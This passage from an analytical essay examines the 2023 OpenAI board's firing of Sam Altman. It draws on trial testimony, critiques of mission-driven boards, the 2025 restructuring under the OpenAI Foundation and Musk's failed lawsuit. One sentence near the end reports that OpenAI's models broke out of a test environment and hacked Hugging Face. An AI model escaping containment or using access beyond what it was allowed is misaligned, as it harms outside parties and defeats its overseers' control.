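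OpenAI published only this summary. The board that commissioned the review had an interest in denying that the previous directors thought the products were unsafe, but no comparable interest in clearing those directors of bad faith. The finding that they did not act in bad faith therefore counts against the theory of a plot.

Since then four of the people closest to the decision have testified. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" and that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Two years earlier, she had said that after her article on Anthropic came out in October 2023, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already talking seriously about firing him (Fortune, 2024). McCauley testified about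 lies, resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events", The Mendocino Voice reported. She also said the board was hearing that others at the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty.

Sutskever's evidence is the most detailed. D'Angelo most likely asked him for screenshots, and Sutskever produced a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever admits that he checked almost none of her information with the people involved, and that he has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also recalls no discussion among the directors about interviewing those people. Both failures reflect poorly on the board's diligence, but Sutskever believed what Murati told him, which one would not expect if the accusations were a pretext.

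Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). In one instance, Futurism reports, Altman wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Even so, she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify removing him.

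All four have reasons to be biased. Toner and McCauley have an interest in defending their decision to fire Altman, and Murati and Sutskever have started their own AI companies. But Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, both of which should have inclined him to go easier on Altman. Altman rejects their whole account and told the jury he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

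Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, gave a rival explanation in an email to colleagues two days after the firing. *Why Sam Altman was fired* summarizes it as a story of fights over computing power, bruised egos and a board ill-equipped to manage the company. Some of this fits the memo, in which Sutskever complained that Altman was telling him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. But Scott was an outsider who heard much of his news from people loyal to Altman, and at best his account explains Sutskever's vote, since D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were not competing with anyone for computing power.

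### Why fear of AI might make candour matter more

The testimony makes it hard to maintain that the complaint about honesty was a cover story, but the directors' beliefs about AI may still have mattered. Murati wanted Altman to stay even though she had seen his behaviour herself, while directors who had heard about much of it from others wanted him gone. Their different jobs may explain this, since she had to keep the company running. But a director who thinks AI could be catastrophic also has more to fear from a chief executive whose word is unreliable.

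OpenAI's outside directors depended on management for their information. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media, according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner was less surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman says that ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. That is a fair defence of the launch, but less reassuring about the next one. McCauley testified that the directors' doubts about their oversight grew just as the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher".

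This mixed reading is compatible with both Shear's statement and WilmerHale's findings, because the directors could have doubted that they would hear about an unsafe product without thinking any particular product was unsafe. It also fits what Sutskever reportedly told staff in the week of the firing, that Altman's conduct had undermined the board's ability to supervise AI development.

Khosla could reply that this is still the wrong religion in a subtler form, and he would have a point if only a believer in AI catastrophe could object to such conduct. But David Schizer, the nonprofit expert who testified for Musk, considered a hypothetical in which a chief executive releases a model without a safety review and falsely tells colleagues that it didn't need one. He said that no board could accept this, even if the model later proved safe. Sutskever concedes that he never knew whether GPT-4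 Turbo, the model in question, had gone through its review. If it had, the directors were wrong about an important fact, but that is different from the ideological capture Khosla accused them of.

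## The claim that mission boards must yield to founders and capital

Khosla and the accelerationists blamed the directors' beliefs, but David Sacks, a venture capitalist and ally of Elon Musk, objected to the arrangement that had put such directors in charge. In a post from the weekend after the firing, which Lichtenberg quotes, Sacks proposed that Altman get his job back and that "founders and investors who have skin in the game" replace the board. He also proposed turning the nonprofit into a C-corp, the usual shareholder-owned form of American company, and giving Musk shares for having put in the first $40 million or more.

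Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, said at a Fortune conference three weeks later that his main takeaway was "don't have weird corporate structures. It never ends well." Robison (2023) reports in *Box CEO Aaron Levie's top takeaway from OpenAI meltdown* that Levie had already been making the point on social media.

Levie's remark is chiefly a prediction, implying that a mission board like OpenAI's will lose once staff and investors turn against it. Sacks's proposals concern who should be in charge. The prediction could be correct and the proposals still wrong, because a board may have been right to resist investors even if it was too weak to succeed.

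### Can a mission board win?

Several writers who sympathized with the board thought it never had much chance. The Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blamed "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" and concluded that investors now controlled OpenAI whatever its legal structure. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI’s drama marks a new and scary era in artificial intelligence* (2023), the MIT professors Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson wrote that Altman's return left AI's future with people "focused on speed and profits". New York magazine's *OpenAI was never going to save us from the robot apocalypse* (2023) called the company's plan for developing AI safely "completely unworkable".

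All three appeared within weeks of the firing, when hardly anyone knew the board's reasons. Acemoglu and Johnson thought the directors were probably troubled by Altman's rush to commercialize, which would make the outcome a fairly clear victory of profit over caution. Later testimony about Altman's honesty complicates that reading, because the staff could hardly weigh evidence that the directors never showed them. "Conspiracy" also poorly describes Nadella's public job offer and a letter that more than 700 people signed.

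Rose Chan Loui, who heads a centre on nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a better explanation in a podcast interview, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. She said that of course the employees wanted Altman back, "because they all have an interest in the for-profit". The nonprofit's original staff had moved to the subsidiary, which left few people to stand up for the nonprofit.

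In a 2015 message reprinted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, Altman already imagined technology that "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit" while the people building it received "startup-like compensation if it works". This arrangement might not matter much with fifteen or twenty researchers. By 2023 it covered nearly the whole workforce, so any decision that put the mission ahead of the share price would cost almost all of them money. OpenAI could have paid its staff differently, though it might then have lost them to Google.

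Other causes of the board's defeat were specific to that weekend: the pending share sale, Microsoft's offer to hire everyone at once, the directors' silence about why they had fired Altman, and a board so small that its majority had depended on Sutskever.

*OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, cautioned during the crisis that OpenAI's unusual structure limited the lessons for other companies. That is right about the share sale and the board's silence, which more careful directors could have avoided. But any mission board at a leading AI company will probably face employees who own shares and backers who pay for the computers. We can't tell from one badly executed firing whether a full board with a documented case would have kept Murati, and some of the staff with her, on its side or only lost more slowly.

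Levie's "never" is too strong. Platformer compared OpenAI's structure to those of the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the company behind the Firefox browser, and the Signal Foundation, which owns the company that runs the messaging app. Neither foundation has had a crisis like OpenAI's. But neither needs billions of dollars for computing, so they show only that a nonprofit can own a company, not that it can keep control of one that depends on so much outside money.

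### Should it yield?

The argument for "skin in the game" is that people decide more carefully when bad decisions lose them money, which is sensible for most companies. But at OpenAI in November 2023, a director with shares would have had to judge Altman's honesty just before the employee share sale, and would have been careful mainly to protect the sale. OpenAI's 2019 voting rule was meant to prevent this kind of conflict.

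Sacks's proposal would also have given investors a degree of control they had agreed in writing to do without. They may have come to regret that agreement, but regretting it gave them little moral claim to more control.

Levie had a better argument, which was that "tens of thousands of products" relied on OpenAI. At the same conference Salman Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy, described how his team had gone to its most senior contacts at Microsoft to make sure that the service would not be interrupted. Khan's pupils had not signed any notice that the mission came first. A board prepared to let the company collapse owes such users at least some warning and a plan for keeping the service running. This is a reason for boards to act carefully rather than to yield, and it applies just as much to investors, who also close products and sell companies.

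Toner and McCauley accepted much of the prediction but rejected the moral conclusion. In The Economist in May 2024, the two former directors argued that companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, so governments must regulate AI. The argument suits them because it attributes their defeat to incentives rather than their own mistakes. But anyone who thinks that mission boards lose and that AI is dangerous would also naturally conclude that restraint has to come from outside the company.

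Legislators could also strengthen boards. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article by Fan and Nguyen on OpenAI and similar companies, discusses requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on security and safety. OpenAI now has such a committee and cannot easily abolish it, as a result of trying to carry out something close to Sacks's third proposal.

### Altman and the new boards

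Sacks's first proposal was fulfilled within days, when Altman returned as chief executive. By late 2024 he was also a director again, on the nonprofit's nine-member board.

Founders and investors did not take over that board. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization that interviewed Chan Loui, described its other members as three technology entrepreneurs, a corporate leader, an economist, a military cybersecurity expert, the head of a charitable foundation and a machine-learning researcher. Seven of the nine had joined within the previous year. The board was more experienced and more conventional than the one that fired Altman. This addresses many of the complaints about competence, but it does not give investors the seats that Sacks wanted for them.

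Some directors do have large financial interests in OpenAI's decisions. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in autumn 2026, cites evidence from the Musk trial that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip maker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. Bret Taylor, the chairman, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. The critics call this self-dealing. Such interests don't prove that any contract was bad, but they are a poor substitute for the kind of stake Sacks had in mind. Unlike OpenAI shareholders, who gain when the company does well, shareholders in a supplier can gain when OpenAI overpays.

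### The attempt to end nonprofit control

After the firing, investors reportedly began to demand that OpenAI end its nonprofit's control, according to Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*. The company started planning to do so in 2024, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October. She had authority because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, in this case all of humanity.

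Under the plan OpenAI set out in December 2024, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would keep a minority shareholding and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. This structure differed slightly from the C-corp Sacks had asked for, but it would have nearly the same effect on who controlled OpenAI.

Former employees, Nobel laureates and a coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits and community groups opposed the plan, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*. So did Musk, who was already suing. In February 2025 he bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's stake, an offer the nonprofit might have trouble refusing, according to 80,000 Hours' *Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party* (2025). Press reports the month before had valued its proposed stake at about $30 billion. Musk had an interest in the outcome because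 he owned a rival AI company, but the nonprofit would still have to explain why it would accept about a third of what he was offering.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the central part of the plan. Its board announced that the nonprofit would keep control, which it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) still maintained that many of its critics' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

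The new corporation would still benefit investors by removing the limit on their returns (Axios, *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*, 2025), so profits above the old cap would no longer go to the nonprofit. Chan Loui saw "something to celebrate" in the decision but wanted to know how the nonprofit would exercise its control (*Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*).

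The reversal counts against a strong version of Levie's prediction, since investors had wanted nonprofit control to end and it survived. But it was not a victory for mission boards, because OpenAI's own board had proposed ending that control, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. This fits Toner and McCauley's argument fairly well.

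### What the nonprofit kept

The recapitalization took effect on 28 October 2025, after both states agreed not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and with the abandoned plan:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety and security decisions |
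| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, for as long as the Foundation holds those shares. The Foundation's board can also remove directors. Other shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the company's board in any twelve months.

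*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, by Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026), points out that the Foundation would keep this control even if it sold its 26 per cent stake. Sacks wanted control to go to the people with money at risk. OpenAI's structure still separates control from financial risk, and the company has filed initial paperwork for a stock-market listing under that structure.

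On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to a model or halt its release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all of the company's board meetings but cannot be a director. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the campaign against the restructuring, called the directors' duty and the committee's power "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

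These are real powers, and stronger on paper than anything in the December 2024 plan. The trouble is who holds them. The Foundation has 11 directors, and by the critics' count nine of them also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline California had set for a second nonprofit-only director. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. (It had tried once, in November 2023, if one believes the directors' account of why they fired Altman.)

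If a majority of today's directors came to distrust Altman as the old board did, they could presumably dismiss him as directors of the company. They would have to weigh the shareholders' interests in that decision, unless it concerned safety or security. It is unclear whether a complaint about candour would count. They could also act for the Foundation to replace the company's board, but they themselves make up most of that board.

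The Foundation also has a large financial interest. A tax filing valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to further shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. New share issues have probably reduced its 26 per cent stake since then. Its warrant will pay out only if the company's shares rise at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. The charity's holdings may therefore provide some of the skin in the game that Sacks was asking for.

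The committee's power to halt releases is also limited in practice, because it cannot prevent harm that a model causes before release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops models too, but its members are part-time directors, and critics doubt that it has the staff to do this properly.

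### Musk's shares and the verdict

Sacks's fourth proposal was not adopted. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million when it was a nonprofit, and donating to a charity does not give the donor shares. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, reports that by the time of the trial Musk wanted $134 billion in damages and OpenAI's return to nonprofit form, whereas his ally Sacks had wanted the nonprofit abolished.

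Musk lost his suit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, when a nine-person jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury had heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for less than two hours. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory jury's finding and dismissed the claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and suggested that an appeal might be futile, according to NTD's *Jury Rules Against Elon Musk in His Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

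OpenAI therefore won without the jury deciding whether it had betrayed its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust, or whether Musk had acted in bad faith by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff, as OpenAI argued in its defence. It was not the jury's job to decide whether the directors had been right to fire Altman, so the trial's useful evidence on that question is the testimony, not the verdict.

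Musk lost because he sued after the time limit for his own claims. California's attorney general gave up no rights in the October 2025 agreement, and his office has confirmed to Bracy's coalition that it is still investigating OpenAI.
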